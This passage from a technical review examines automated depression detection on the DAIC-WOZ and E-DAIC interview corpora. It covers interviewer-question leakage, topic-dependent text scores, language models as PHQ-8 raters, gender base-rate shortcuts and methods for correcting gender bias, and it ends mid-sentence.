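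Lin had eleven language models estimate PHQ-8 scores from Ellie's lines alone, without training them on the task. Their median AUROC was 0.59, just under the 0.60 Lin had predicted. This probably understates what a trained classifier could exploit, because a classifier can learn which questions go with which label, while the untrained models had to infer what each question implied.

Ellie's questions leak the label, and models can learn to use the leak. Whether the questions reveal more than the participant's own words depends on the model and the set of interviews, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Watawana and colleagues make. Any paper that uses both sides of the conversation should therefore also report the score from Ellie's side alone.

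Developers have started to respond to interviewer bias. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026), which introduces the PsyGAT system, acknowledges that interviewer prompts can inflate results on DAIC-WOZ. *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection* (Zhang and Poellabauer, 2025) points out that recent systems gained accuracy by focusing on hand-picked questions and answers about mental health, and proposes adversarial learning to reduce the interviewer's influence.

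### Text scores follow the topic

A model that sees only the participant's words may still depend on the topic of conversation. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke tested this by comparing passages from the same E-DAIC interview. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded each passage from 0 to 3 for how directly it dealt with depressive symptoms and noted whether the speakers were talking about themselves. They then ran their text and audio detectors on each person's symptom-heavy and symptom-light passages, with at least ten seconds of speech from each.

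The text detector's probability of depression was 0.422 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio detector's hardly changed (−0.004). Among the 132 people with usable passages for both detectors, the text detector's shift exceeded the audio detector's by an average of 0.409, and it was larger in all five training runs.

The person and the label are the same in both passages, so the text score depends heavily on the topic. Someone's score could rise from 0.2 to 0.6 when they switch from talking about a holiday to talking about their sleep. But any good text model should show some increase, because ten seconds about a holiday contain less evidence about depression. The flat audio score is not necessarily a strength, because audio models have done little better than chance on this corpus, and a detector that has learned nothing about depression would also give steady scores. Ishikawa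 and Duke acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on how gpt-oss-20b graded the passages.

A more informative test would use only passages in which people say little about symptoms. If a text model could still distinguish depressed from non-depressed people, it would be using something beyond the symptoms they report.

Ishikawa and Duke describe the text signal as "not necessarily invalid", since clinicians also judge depression by what patients say about their mood, sleep and appetite. They are clearly right, because a psychiatrist should not ignore a patient's account of their symptoms and history. But it is misleading to claim that a model has found subtle signs of depression in language when it has mostly detected people talking about depression.

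### Large language models as raters

The reply works best for a large language model that has had no training on these interviews, because it can only use Ellie's questions as a human reader would. On E-DAIC, gpt-oss-120b ranked people much better than the text classifier that Ishikawa and Duke trained, but it was also given Ellie's turns, so the comparison can't show how much those turns helped. Lin's results suggest that Ellie's turns aren't essential, because the set-ups used only the participants' speech and had a median AUROC of 0.78 on the 86 software-run interviews.

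Lee, Han and Woo (2026) give the most detailed study of this approach in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*. They gave Llama 3.1-70B the whole conversation, including Ellie's turns, and had it answer 23 questions about the participant on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight covered the PHQ-8 symptoms, five covered language (for example, how negative it was), and ten covered cognitive distortions, such as expecting the worst without good reason. They then fitted a linear regression on 140 DAIC-WOZ interviews to predict the PHQ-8 total from the answers. They also tried other questions. The table gives the mean absolute error on 46 test interviews.

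| What the language model rated | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| All 23 questions | 2.91 |
| Eight symptoms only | 2.97 |
| Five language questions only | 3.40 |
| Ten cognitive distortions only | 3.60 |
| Overall severity, in one question | 3.51 |
| Unrelated topics, such as politics, music and food | 5.12 |

Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of about 5 points, so these are good results. Without retraining, the same regression had an error of 2.86 on the 86 software-run interviews. This is evidence that the regression doesn't depend on the operator's habits, although the software followed a similar script.

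Nearly all of the system's accuracy comes from the eight symptom questions. Adding the other 15 reduces the error by only 0.06 points, so the system is essentially filling in the PHQ-8 from the transcript. The language questions alone do much better than guessing, but the model rated negative language from the whole interview, where descriptions of symptoms such as insomnia and hopelessness also count as negative language. It also rated 137 of the 140 training participants 8 out of 10 for self-focused language, so it could hardly use this commonly reported sign of depression.

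The unrelated questions are a useful control because they show that information about depression does not leak into the prediction when the model rates something else. But none of the controls removes Ellie's turns, so her question "how long ago were you diagnosed" may still raise the ratings for low mood. The error of 2.91 may also be slightly low by chance. It ranged from 2.85 to 3.45 over ten runs with some randomness in the model's answers, and was 3.22 with a reworded prompt.

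Trained systems still score higher on the DAIC-WOZ development set. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* reports a macro-F1 of 0.763 for GPT-5.5 with four worked examples, against 0.90 for PsyGAT, and concludes that prompting alone is not enough. But developers can tune a trained system to this set, and at least one high-scoring system in the comparison, SEGA, uses Ellie's prompts. Part of the gap may therefore come from shortcuts that a prompted model cannot learn.

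More seriously, language models' ratings depend on the set-up. In an analysis of 330 of Lin's 880 set-ups, the choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. On average, two randomly chosen set-ups disagreed on 40% of participants, even when both had an AUROC of at least 0.70. Half of all set-ups flagged the same participant, whose PHQ-8 total was 5.

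Most of this disagreement arises because some set-ups give higher scores than others, which is fairly easy to correct. When Lin used 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores to reset each threshold, accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. The gpt-oss-120b model needed a similar correction on E-DAIC, where the best cut-off for the probability of depression it output was about 0.15 instead of 0.5. The regression of Lee and colleagues serves the same purpose, using 140 labelled interviews.

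Even with thresholds reset so that every set-up flagged the same number of people, pairs of set-ups with an AUROC of at least 0.70 made different decisions about 18% of participants. Adding Ellie's turns to the participant's speech changed 17% of decisions under the same condition, so the interviewer's words affect who gets flagged. Lin's models were fairly small, and none wrote out reasoning before answering. Larger models ranked people better, and the models used by Lee and colleagues or in clinics may be more consistent.

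### Disclosed and undisclosed depression

These systems could either summarise depression that a person has already disclosed or detect depression that the person has not mentioned. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) draws a related distinction between language elicited by a clinical assessment and language that people produce in everyday life. Ellie's interviews produce the first kind of language, since they include direct questions about symptoms and treatment.

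A model could usefully summarise a conversation that has already taken place by drafting a PHQ-8, which a clinician could check against what the patient said. Ellie's questions are legitimate context for this task, because the aim is to record the answers accurately. The natural comparison is with a clinician who heard the same conversation, or with handing the patient the form, which takes a few minutes.

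Detecting undisclosed depression would matter more for screening, but there is far less evidence that text models can do it. One of Lin's instructions was to rate only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported and treat the rest as absent. This lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points, so under the other instructions the models evidently added points for symptoms that nobody had mentioned. Some of those guesses may have been right, but many were probably wrong, because nine of the 11 models typically overestimated PHQ-8 totals.

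DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC can only partly test whether a model detects depression that participants don't disclose, because the labels also depend on disclosure. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie. Anyone who hid their symptoms on the form is labelled as not depressed, so a model that correctly detected their depression would be scored as wrong. Researchers can still measure how well a model identifies people who reported symptoms on the form but not in the interview. They would need to find those people from the transcripts and report sensitivity for them separately. DAIC-WOZ has only 57 depressed participants, so there may be too few in this group for a precise estimate.

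## How does the gender imbalance change what a model predicts?

A model that receives only the participant's voice cannot use Ellie's questions, but it can usually distinguish women's voices from men's. Gender also helps predict the label in the DAIC-WOZ training set, where 17 of the 44 women (38.6%) are labelled depressed, compared with 14 of the 63 men (22.2%).

### Why a model learns to score women higher

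Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For yes/no labels, the loss is usually cross-entropy. When the model gives someone a probability p of being depressed, the prediction adds −ln(p) to the loss if they are depressed and −ln(1 − p) if they are not.

A model that ignores the recordings does best by predicting the overall depression rate, 0.29, for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.602. Predicting 0.386 for every woman and 0.222 for every man lowers the average loss to 0.586. The improvement is less than 3%, but ordinary training does not distinguish between gains that come from gender and gains that come from signs of depression.

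Based on gender alone, the odds of depression are 17 to 27 for a woman and 14 to 49 for a man, so hers are 2.2 times as high. Both probabilities are below 0.5, so a model using that threshold would flag neither person. Gender can change the prediction when the model combines it with other evidence. Suppose slow speech is twice as common among depressed people as among other people of the same gender. Slow speech then doubles the odds for both, which raises the probability to 0.56 for the woman and 0.36 for the man, so the model flags only the woman even though they speak equally slowly.

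Balancing the two classes before training, which many researchers do because most participants are not depressed, makes gender bias in the predictions worse. DepAudioNet randomly drops non-depressed recordings until 31 of each class remain. On average, the 31 remaining non-depressed participants are 11 women and 20 men, so 61% of the remaining women and 41% of the remaining men are depressed. After this balancing, a model that learned only gender would predict depression for every woman and for none of the men.

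A model can easily learn the shortcut from pitch. Suppose every woman in the training set spoke at 210 Hz and every man at 120 Hz, whether depressed or not. The depressed group would average 169 Hz and the non-depressed group 152 Hz, only because the depressed group has a larger share of women. A model could learn from this that a high voice indicates depression, even though Di and colleagues found lower pitch in depressed Chinese women.

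In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) used the same 107 training recordings to rank the 88 eGeMAPS measurements by how well each separated depressed from non-depressed participants. The top five, four measures of pitch and one of vocal resonance, were all among the 20 that best separated women from men.

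Acoustic models probably learn more than gender. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics*, used speaker embeddings, which come from networks trained to recognise who is talking and also encode gender. They compared repeated recordings of the same people from Vocal Mind, a separate corpus, and found that the embeddings shifted as the severity of a person's depression changed. Gender cannot explain these shifts because they occurred within the same person.

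The unequal depression rates are a separate problem from the unequal numbers of women and men. Having fewer women gives a model less speech for learning how depressed women sound, but if 29% of each group were depressed, gender would not help it predict the label. With 50 women and 50 men, of whom 20 and 10 were depressed, a model could still take the full shortcut of predicting depression from gender. Randomly removing 19 men from the DAIC-WOZ training set would equalise the numbers but still leave about 22% of the men depressed. Hu and colleagues blur the distinction by calling women the majority group, although their training data has 63 women and 79 men.

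### Bailey and Plumbley's experiment

Bailey and Plumbley pointed out the unequal base rates and tested whether models use them. The code for DepAudioNet was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description and chose the missing learning-rate settings themselves. Their two versions had macro-F1 scores of 0.627 and 0.634 on the development set, slightly above the original's 0.610.

They then divided the training recordings into depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men, and randomly kept 14 from each group to match the number of depressed men. Half the recordings for each gender now came from depressed people, so gender alone could not help a model predict depression. They retrained DepAudioNet and their raw-audio models on these 56 recordings and tested them on the unchanged development set. The table shows each score before and after balancing.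 "Fast" and "slow" refer to how quickly the learning rate fell during training.

| Model | Macro-F1 | F1, depressed women | F1, depressed men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet, fast | 0.627 → 0.539 | 0.619 → 0.397 | 0.279 → 0.264 |
| DepAudioNet, slow | 0.634 → 0.549 | 0.641 → 0.449 | 0.277 → 0.324 |
| Raw audio, one layer, fast | 0.604 → 0.609 | 0.537 → 0.470 | 0.417 → 0.502 |
| Raw audio, one layer, slow | 0.619 → 0.641 | 0.547 → 0.418 | 0.471 → 0.555 |
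| Raw audio, two layers, fast | 0.648 → 0.617 | 0.582 → 0.419 | 0.387 → 0.507 |
| Raw audio, two layers, slow | 0.658 → 0.630 | 0.615 → 0.462 | 0.267 → 0.598 |

DepAudioNet's macro-F1 fell by about 14% of its original value in both versions. The raw-audio results ranged from a fall of 5% to a rise of nearly 4%. Bailey and Plumbley conclude that the gender imbalance can inflate reported performance, especially for models that use mel-spectrograms, and that raw audio may be more robust.

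The F1 scores also give a rough estimate of how many people each model flagged as depressed. Before balancing, the first DepAudioNet model flagged about 11 or 12 of the 19 women and only two of the 16 men. It found about six of the seven depressed women and one of the five depressed men. After balancing, it flagged about six women and three or four men, but found only two or three of the depressed women and still one of the depressed men.

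After balancing, F1 fell for depressed women and non-depressed men in all six comparisons, and rose for depressed men in five. This would be expected if balancing made the models flag fewer women and more men. The raw-audio model in the last row also shifted, flagging about one man before balancing and about eight afterwards. Its overall score hardly changed, so raw audio may keep the score stable without making the predictions independent of gender.

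### Did the imbalance inflate the score?

The evidence that the imbalance inflated the scores is much weaker. In the development set, 37% of women and 31% of men are labelled depressed, so gender predicts the label much less well there than in training. The next table shows how a rule that flags every woman and no man would score on each official set.

| Set | Depressed people found | Non-depressed people flagged | Youden's J | Macro-F1 |
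|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 of 31 | 27 of 76 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Development | 7 of 12 | 12 of 23 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Test | 7 of 14 | 17 of 33 | −0.02 | 0.47 |

Using the shortcut alone, this detector gets 18 of 35 decisions right on the development set, 0.5 more than a coin toss would on average. DepAudioNet's errors rose from about 12 to about 14 after balancing, so losing the shortcut probably explains only part of the increase.

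The small number of people could explain much of the rest. With only five depressed men, classifying one of them differently changes male sensitivity by 20 percentage points. For one depressed woman, the change in female sensitivity is 14 points. All six comparisons use the same 35 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent samples.

Balancing also changed which recordings the models learned from. DepAudioNet's ordinary class balancing leaves 62 recordings and the gender-balanced version leaves 56, a similar amount of data, but the gender-balanced set has fewer depressed women and fewer non-depressed men. Losing a few informative interviews can hurt a model this small. Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the random selection many times and comparing the results with control sets of 56 recordings that keep the original base rates.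 Bailey and Plumbley report no such control and describe their study as a proof of concept on one dataset and one architecture.

### Later measurements on DAIC-WOZ

The official test set is better for detecting this bias because women and men in it have almost the same rate of depression, so using gender as a shortcut does not improve a model's score.

Hu and colleagues used this set in their December 2025 paper. They trained two acoustic models on the combined training and development sets, in which 38% of women and 24% of men are depressed. STA gives more weight to the most informative moments of a recording, and NetVLAD compresses answers of different lengths into vectors of one size. Before any correction, STA flagged women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men, and NetVLAD 1.9 times.

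Koek's master's thesis, *Gender Fairness in Depression Severity Prediction using Multimodal Models* (2024), used the same training and test data. Its models use either the sound of the voice or the words to predict the eight PHQ-8 answers, then add up the predictions. The published ratios and accuracies from both studies fit the following counts.

| Model | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Other women flagged (of 17) | Other men flagged (of 16) |
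|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA (audio) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| NetVLAD (audio) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Koek, audio | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Koek, text | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Hu and colleagues say that models tend to over-diagnose women and do worse on men. Both of their baselines fit the first claim, but whether they fit the second depends on the measure. STA missed five of the seven depressed men, yet its accuracy was higher for men (70%) than for women (67%) because it wrongly flagged so few men as depressed. NetVLAD had almost the same macro-F1 for men (0.775) and women (0.772), even though it missed three depressed men and one depressed woman. Reporting only accuracy or macro-F1 by gender can therefore hide this bias.

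The STA result is suggestive, but a gap in flagging rates at least as large would arise about 6% of the time even if gender made no difference. Both baselines also appear to receive the participant's gender as an explicit input, so they are better evidence that a model will use gender when given it than that a model will infer it from the voice.

Koek concludes that audio models tend to favour women and text models tend to favour men. For the two plain models in the table, the difference in sensitivity is one person in each direction. Koek and *U-Fair* (2025), another study of these corpora, both count a model as fair if the ratio between the two groups' results is between 0.8 and 1.2. A model that detects four depressed women and three depressed men has a ratio of 1.33, so one person is enough to make it "unfair".

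Some models show the opposite bias. The multimodal system in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews* identified all seven depressed men in this test set but only one of the seven depressed women. Training base rates alone would not produce that result. Yang and colleagues tested on held-out participants from the training set, and the direction of the gap varied with the number of measurements used. With all 88, balanced accuracy was 53% for women and 50% for men, and the model flagged one man and one woman. The similarity between these scores means little because both are close to chance. With the 20 or 60 measurements most related to depression, accuracy was higher for men, but with 30 it was higher for women.

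### E-DAIC tests something different

On E-DAIC, using gender as a shortcut could raise a model's test score substantially. *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) splits the recordings into segments of about ten seconds. In its test set, 74% of the women's segments come from depressed speakers, compared with 19% of the men's. Labelling every woman's segment as depressed and every man's as not depressed would give a macro-F1 of 0.73, higher than any model in the study, with or without bias correction. The three uncorrected models scored between 0.55 and 0.57.

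These percentages come from very few women. Dumpala and colleagues list 92 women among 219 interviews, which is the combined size of the E-DAIC training and development sets. E-DAIC has 105 women altogether, which leaves about 13 in the test set.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three speech encoders, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and all three had a higher F1 for detecting depression in women than in men. For wav2vec 2.0, the scores were 0.62 for women and 0.22 for men. But F1 rises with the share of segments that come from depressed speakers. Labelling every segment as depressed would score 0.85 for women and 0.32 for men, so these figures cannot show which group a model classifies better.

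Sensitivity, which can be estimated from the published F1 scores, is a fairer comparison. Of the three models, only wav2vec 2.0 showed the expected gap, recognising about 50% of depressed women's segments and 25% of depressed men's. HuBERT and WavLM recognised a larger share of the men's segments (43% against 35% for HuBERT, and 28% against 23% for WavLM), but these figures are approximate because the study's tables do not fully agree.

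*Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) found little or no gender gap for most of the models it tested. Cameron, Cheong and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers on E-DAIC using five-fold cross-validation, with the same proportions of women, men and depressed people in each fold. For the best acoustic model, the ratio of positive predictions for women to men was 1.00, and accuracy differed by five percentage points. They also found no significant difference between depressed and non-depressed participants in any of three groups of acoustic features, and no sign that the effect of depression on these features depended on gender.

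However, "positive" probably means "not depressed" in these results. The best acoustic model had an accuracy of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.80. About 31% of participants were depressed, so at that accuracy the F1 for the depressed class could be at most 0.67. If the fairness ratio also treats "not depressed" as positive, it will tend to be close to 1 even for a biased model. For example, a model that labels 90% of women and 95% of men as not depressed has a ratio of 0.95, although it labels women as depressed at twice the rate of men. The study is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than its ratios suggest.

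Unequal base rates can lead acoustic models to flag women as depressed more readily than men, and the DAIC-WOZ results from Bailey and Plumbley and from Hu and colleagues fit that explanation. But the size of the gap varies greatly between models, and there are too few depressed people of either gender to estimate it well.

### Is the higher rate among women real?

Women have higher rates of depression than men in the general population. Yang and colleagues cite a review that put the global 12-month prevalence of major depression at 5.8% for women and 3.5% for men. They also cite an analysis of representative US samples in which women's odds of a diagnosis were 1.95 times men's. The odds ratio in the DAIC-WOZ training set is 2.2, so the imbalance could reflect a real difference.

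The sample is too small to settle this. The difference in the training set was not statistically significant (P = 0.066). Across all 189 participants, the odds ratio is 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.0, which includes both the US figure and no difference.

Recruitment could also have changed the rates of depression among women and men. If the veterans in the sample were mostly men and had a higher rate of depression than other men, they would have narrowed the gap between women and men. The released files do not identify veterans, so researchers cannot check this from the files. Differences in how women and men fill in the questionnaire could have a small effect on the rates too.

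### When may a model use gender?

If depression really is more common among the women a service screens than among the men, a model that ignores gender can give less accurate probabilities. Yang and colleagues argue that models should preserve meaningful differences between groups, and they criticise their own for not doing so. A model that uses the correct base rates can satisfy sufficiency, which means that a score of 0.4, for example, indicates the same chance of depression for a woman as for a man.

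Gender can also help a model use other evidence. A pitch of 150 Hz is low for most women and high for most men, so a model given the speaker's gender can better detect an unusually low voice. *Gender-aware Estimation of Depression Severity Level in a Multimodal Setting*, by Qureshi, Dias and colleagues, added gender as an input to a severity model on DAIC-WOZ. The mean squared error of the combined audio, video and text model fell from 24.12 to 20.06. Women's higher average score explains little of this, because knowing only each gender's average would reduce the squared error by about 0.8 in the training set. The gain may therefore come from better use of the other evidence, or from chance. Models that used only one type of data improved much less when gender was added, and Qureshi and colleagues call the larger gain an anomaly, which they attribute to the small dataset.

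Using the base rate mainly harms depressed men, because the model needs stronger evidence to flag them than to flag women. Koek cites earlier work in which doctors were more likely to diagnose depression in women than in men with similar questionnaire scores. A detector with the same tendency could make depression in men even harder to notice.

Using each gender's base rate of depression is easiest to defend when the rates come from the people the tool will screen. Rates from 107 people in Los Angeles are a poor guide to a clinic where referral may have made depression equally common among female and male patients. Gender should also be an explicit input, so that the clinic can see its effect and change the assumed rates. A model that infers gender from pitch makes the same adjustment, but the clinic cannot see it, and the developers may describe the result as a sign of depression in the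 voice.

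## Can the gender gap be corrected?

Researchers can try to correct the gap by changing the training data, the way the model learns, or its finished predictions. Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues tested methods of all three kinds in *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction*. Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes later wrote in *FairReFuse* that existing methods do not fully remove gender bias. Every method also requires choosing what should be equal between men and women, and the main fairness criteria conflict with one another.

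### Why the criteria conflict

When the error rates are equal, a flag is less reliable in the group with less depression. In odds, the relation is:

odds for a flagged person = (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate) × odds in the group

In the DAIC-WOZ training set, the odds of depression are 17 to 27 for women and 14 to 49 for men. If a detector has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 for both, its false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) is 0.20, and a positive result multiplies the odds of depression by 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5. A flagged woman then has a 69% chance of being depressed (odds of 2.2 to 1), and a flagged man has a 50% chance (1 to 1).

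For a flag to indicate the same probability of depression in men and women, it would have to multiply the odds of depression for men by 7.7 instead of 3.5. At the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate for men would have to fall from 20% to 9%, so men and women would no longer have equal error rates. Both goals can be met if the detector raises no false alarms or if depression is equally common in men and women.

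Depression is almost equally common among women and men in the official DAIC-WOZ test set, so a method can do well on every fairness criterion there. In a clinic where depression is more common among women, users of the same method may have to choose between those criteria.

### Changing the training data

Bailey and Plumbley balanced their data by discarding recordings, and their models then did worse on depressed women. Reweighing keeps every recording but changes how much each one counts in training. Each recording's weight is the share of its label, depressed or non-depressed, in the whole training set divided by that label's share within the speaker's gender. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, a depressed man would count 1.30 times, a depressed woman 0.75, a non-depressed woman 1.16 and a non-depressed man 0.91. Depressed people would then make up 29% of the weighted data for each gender.

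After balancing or reweighing, gender alone no longer helps a model predict depression in the training data. If depression changed women's and men's speech in the same way, either method would bring their error rates closer together. But where depression really is more common in women, a score of 0.4 would mean a higher chance of depression for a woman than for a man.

Developers can also normalise the features within each gender. A woman whose pitch is lower than that of 70% of women then gets the same value as a man whose pitch is lower than that of 70% of men. The model can no longer identify gender from average pitch, but it can still detect a voice that is low for a woman. However, if more women than men are depressed and depression slows speech, women will speak more slowly on average. Normalising erases this difference too, which pushes the model towards flagging both genders at equal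 rates.

The best evidence on these methods comes from surveys and health records instead of speech. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) trained models on four populations. Before correction, their logistic regression models had the following gaps in sensitivity.

| Population | People | Depressed | Women's sensitivity minus men's |
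|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN (US, age 18, many at risk of maltreatment) | 911 | 363 | 0.41 |
| FUUS (French students) | 4,184 | 528 | Not significant |
| NHANES (US population survey) | 36,259 | 3,168 | 0.17 |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 18,112 | 0.11 |

The French students were the only group in which depression was equally common in both sexes, which fits the base-rate explanation. Deleting the sex column helped only partly, because other columns also carried information about sex, as a person's voice would.

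Reweighing and within-group normalising worked better. According to Dang and colleagues, both raised sensitivity in the worse-served group and reduced false alarms in the other, usually with little loss of accuracy. The NHANES and UK Biobank samples are so large that chance is unlikely to explain their gaps. But when they corrected for sex in LONGSCAN, balanced accuracy fell noticeably with every method. LONGSCAN was their smallest sample, though it has nearly five times as many people as DAIC-WOZ.

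For speech, Hu and colleagues compared two data methods on the DAIC-WOZ test set. Sub-sampling kept 19 recordings from each combination of gender and label, or 76 of the 142 available. MixFeat adds artificial participants by blending the features of two real ones with the same gender and label. The published scores correspond to these counts:

| Model and method | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Other women flagged (of 17) | Other men flagged (of 16) |
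|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA, no correction | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| STA, sub-sampling | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| STA, MixFeat | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| NetVLAD, no correction | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| NetVLAD, sub-sampling | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| NetVLAD, MixFeat | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Sub-sampling made STA's flagging rates for women and men almost equal, but each model found two fewer depressed women and only one more depressed man. With MixFeat, each model found one more depressed man and no fewer depressed women. This is the better outcome for patients, but one extra man is too little evidence to establish that MixFeat works. Hu and colleagues rate MixFeat below their own method, partly because the models still flagged women 1.37 times as often as men.

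Koek also tried MixFeat on a different audio model. The model then detected five depressed women instead of four, and still three men, so the ratio of women's to men's sensitivity rose from 1.33 to 1.67, further from equality. By this measure the model became less fair, even though it missed one fewer depressed woman and no more men.

Narrowing the gender gap can make a model less accurate. Koek split the interviews of under-represented groups into parts to create more training examples. The audio model then had equal sensitivity for women and men, but its root mean square error rose from 5.45 to 6.20 points. PHQ-8 scores in the training and development sets have a standard deviation of 5.75, so the model was probably no better than predicting the average for everyone. With the text model, splitting brought the false-alarm rates for women and men close together, but the model missed one more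 depressed woman and one more depressed man.

### Changing how the model learns

Training separate models for women and men makes sense if depression affects their speech differently, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In CMDC, a Chinese corpus of 78 people, Cameron and colleagues found that depression's effect on the voice spectrum differed by gender for every question they analysed, but they found no such difference in E-DAIC.

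Separate models also need enough data, and on DAIC-WOZ the men's model would have only 14 depressed people to learn from. Koek tried a milder version in which women and men shared the same audio and text models but had different weights for combining them. The best audio weight was 0.20 for women and 0.51 for men. Gender-specific weights slightly reduced the root mean square error in cross-validation, from 4.82 to 4.78, but raised it on the test set from 4.35 to 4.62. They also raised the ratio of women's to men's sensitivity on the test set from 1.00 to 1.33. The weights had probably fitted chance differences between a few dozen people.

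*U-Fair* trains one model but adjusts its loss by gender. The model predicts the eight PHQ-8 answers separately, and training learns an uncertainty, σ, for each answer and each gender. The loss is the average over the two genders of

Σ (L / σ² + log σ),

where L is the prediction loss for one answer and the sum runs over all eight. An answer that is hard to predict for women gets a large σ for women, and so counts for less. The log σ term stops training from simply making every σ huge. The method does not impose a fairness criterion. It relies on better predictions for each gender to bring fairness with them.

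On DAIC-WOZ, the gender-adjusted loss overcorrected the gap. Women's sensitivity was 0.45 times men's with the simplest version of the model and 1.46 times men's with the adjusted loss, while overall sensitivity rose from 0.50 to 0.60. If the evaluation data had equal numbers of depressed women and men, as the official test set does, these figures imply that women's sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 and men's fell from about 0.7 to 0.5. Predicting the eight answers without any gender adjustment gave a ratio of 0.78, which is closer to equality than either.

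The paper's overall figures also conflict. Its sensitivity of 0.60 and balanced accuracy of 0.63 imply a specificity of 0.66. With that sensitivity and specificity, accuracy cannot be the reported 0.80.

*FairReFuse* uses a causal adjustment. The researchers treat gender as a confounder, something that affects the recording and can also mislead the model about the label. The adjusted prediction is

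P(Y | do(X)) = Σₛ P(Y | X, R(X, s)) P(s),

where X is the recording, Y the label, s a gender and R the model's internal features. In words, the model averages its prediction over both genders, according to their shares in the training data, instead of relying on the gender that the voice suggests. A second network then combines audio and video, taking into account how well each prediction agrees with those for similar people.

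Cheong and colleagues report fairer results on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and a set of YouTube vlogs, with the largest gains on the vlogs. However, they count 19% of DAIC-WOZ participants and 24% of E-DAIC participants as depressed, whereas the usual PHQ-8 cut-off gives 30% and 31%. The E-DAIC figure matches the faulty flags in the released files, so some people in their non-depressed group had probably screened positive.

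Adversarial training can target gender in the same way as speaker identity. Kim and colleagues add a gender classifier, and the total loss is

L = L(depression) + λ L(gender).

The gender classifier's training signal changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns features that make gender harder to guess. The weight λ starts near zero and rises to 1 over 200 training steps.

If this worked perfectly, the features would contain no information about gender, and the model would flag women and men equally often. But when more women than men are depressed, features that indicate depression are also related to gender, so removing all information about gender would remove some information about depression.

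The table gives the results on E-DAIC before and after adversarial training. The sensitivities are estimates from the published F1 scores.

| Encoder | F1, depressed men | F1, depressed women | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 25% → 17% | 50% → 51% |
| HuBERT | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.47 → 0.49 | 43% → 39% | 35% → 34% |
| WavLM | 0.27 → 0.28 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 28% → 22% | 23% → 27% |

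Kim and colleagues' method hardly changed the F1 gap between men and women for two encoders and widened it for WavLM, although they say it reduced the gap remarkably. Men's F1 rose because the models raised fewer false alarms. For wav2vec 2.0, the share of non-depressed men's segments that the model flagged fell from about 23% to 4%. However, all three models recognised a smaller share of depressed men's segments than before.

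The headline result, a 13-point rise in HuBERT's macro-F1, is not credible as published. It depends on an F1 of 0.58 for depressed speakers of both genders together, but a pooled F1 is a weighted average of the scores for men (0.34) and women (0.49), so it must lie between them. WavLM's figures have the same problem. The rise is also surprising because gender predicts the label so well on this test set that removing gender information should, if anything, lower the score.

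The method looked better for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), where detection had been worse for women. WavLM's F1 for PTSD in women rose from 0.11 to 0.42, while the score for men stayed at about 0.5. But the test set contains only about 13 women, and Kim and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

The evidence that the features lost information about gender is a two-dimensional plot in which women and men overlap more after training, though some separation remains. A more convincing test would be to train a new classifier to predict gender from the finished features and report its accuracy.

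### Changing the prediction

The most direct correction is to use a different threshold for each gender. Dang and colleagues propose keeping the usual threshold of 0.5 for the better-served group and moving the other group's threshold until its sensitivity in the training data matches that of the whole population. They aim for equal sensitivity, known as equal opportunity, which is one of the two conditions of equalised odds. They accept more false alarms in the worse-served group, arguing that clinicians can correct a false alarm but may never see a person the model missed. The better-served group's predictions stay the same, so its sensitivity does not fall.

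This method ranked best in 18 of Dang and colleagues' 32 comparisons, which covered sex, income, ethnicity and other attributes. Reweighing ranked best in 12. The ranking combined accuracy and fairness, with more weight on accuracy. Another method, which altered the predicted probabilities to equalise the share of missed cases across groups, usually lowered accuracy. Dang and colleagues also found that correcting for one attribute often made a model less fair on another.

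Thresholds are easy to explain and change, but setting them takes data. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, classifying one depressed man differently changes the sensitivity for men by seven percentage points. Koek examined the text model's scores and found too little evidence that separate thresholds would make the model fairer to women.

Counterfactual inference is more elaborate. Hu and colleagues start from a causal graph with two routes to the decision:

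- gender → decision
- gender and voice → combined features → decision

They regard the first route as bias and the second as legitimate. To remove the first, they calculate what the model would predict from gender alone and subtract it:

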